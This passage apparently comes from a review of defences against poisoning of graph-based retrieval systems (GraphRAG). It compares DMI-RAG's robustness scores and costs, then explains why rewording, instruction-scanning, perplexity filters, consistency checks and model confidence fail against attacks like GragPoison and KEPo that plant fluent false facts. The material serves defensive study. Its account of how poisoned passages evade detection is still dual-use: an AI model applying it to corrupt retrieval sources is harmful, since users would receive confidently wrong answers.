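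The test corrupted 30% of the graph's edges, split equally among the three kinds of damage. The table shows exact-match scores on HotpotQA. ATM, the best existing method in the comparison, also trains a model against misleading material but treats the graph as plain text.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | ATM | DMI-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 38.2 | 43.1 | 46.2 |
| 30% of edges corrupted | 19.5 | 30.2 | 39.8 |
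| Share of score lost | 49.0% | 29.9% | 13.9% |

DMI-RAG also had the highest score on the clean graph, so the added robustness didn't reduce accuracy here. But training took three or four rounds of about 13 hours each on 16 A100 graphics processors, or roughly 620–830 processor-hours in total. Training used 3.5 times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning, and answers took 38% longer. Fei and colleagues call the extra overhead when answering negligible, but many operators would notice a delay of that size. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

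Corrupting 30% of all edges is a different problem from changing the one edge that a question depends on. The scores measure general accuracy, not how often an attacker could obtain a chosen answer. Training also can't restore a deleted fact, so the model still needs another route to the answer or must have memorised it.

Fei and colleagues considered three attacks by someone who knew the whole defence. One targeted the first part of the training, another made only small changes, and the third targeted both parts at once. They report that changes that evaded one part became easier for the other to detect. However, they focus mainly on detection and don't give the accuracy of the answers or the rate of planted ones. The claim that DMI-RAG resists informed attackers therefore needs a fuller test.

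### Checks that miss a fluent false fact

Several less demanding defences check the wording of the question, the text or the answer for signs of an attack, but they had little effect on attacks designed for graphs.

Rewording a question can weaken attacks on text search that depend on the question's exact words. When Liang and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each question and averaged the results, GragPoison's success rate fell by only 0 to 2.9 percentage points. The new versions still named the same entities, and so led to the same false relation.

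Chen and colleagues found the same with KEPo on Microsoft GraphRAG, where rewording lowered KEPo's success rate by at most 0.3 points. Telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text and scanning that text for hidden prompts each lowered it by at most 0.6 points, which is unsurprising because KEPo plants an ordinary-looking story with no commands in it.

Perplexity filters flag text that a language model predicts unusually poorly. Liang and colleagues measured how well perplexity separated planted from clean passages using AUC, a score on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.53 for planted text written by GPT-4o and 0.68 for text written by a Llama model. Catching 80% of the Llama passages meant wrongly flagging 60% of the clean ones. At those rates, a filter applied to 10,000 passages, 100 of them planted, would flag 80 planted passages and 5,940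 clean ones.

Fluent text about a false fact is as predictable as fluent text about a true one, so this defence weakens as language models write more fluently. It has even less to detect when an attacker changes only a few words of an existing passage. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* reports that such edits evaded existing defences.

Liang and colleagues also removed an instruction that discouraged GraphRAG's model from using its own knowledge, which lowered GragPoison's success rate by 0.9 to 5.8 points. It was a mild test, because they didn't tell the model to check the retrieved facts. Stronger instructions might help with well-known subjects, but probably not with GragPoison's invented changes, which postdate the model's training data.

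One consistency check generated three answers to each question and had a language model compare the reasoning behind them, on the assumption that conflicting evidence would make the answers vary. It stopped roughly 10% of attacks on the geography and medical questions and was ineffective on the cyber-security ones, while adding computation to every question. All three answers draw on the same retrieved material, so a persuasive false fact can mislead the model in the same way each time.

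The model's own confidence is no more reliable. He had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. On the clean graph, 91.4% of the answers it rated 5 were correct. On a graph where the text-level attack had targeted half the questions, that figure fell to 61.6%, but the model still gave the top rating to three quarters of its answers.
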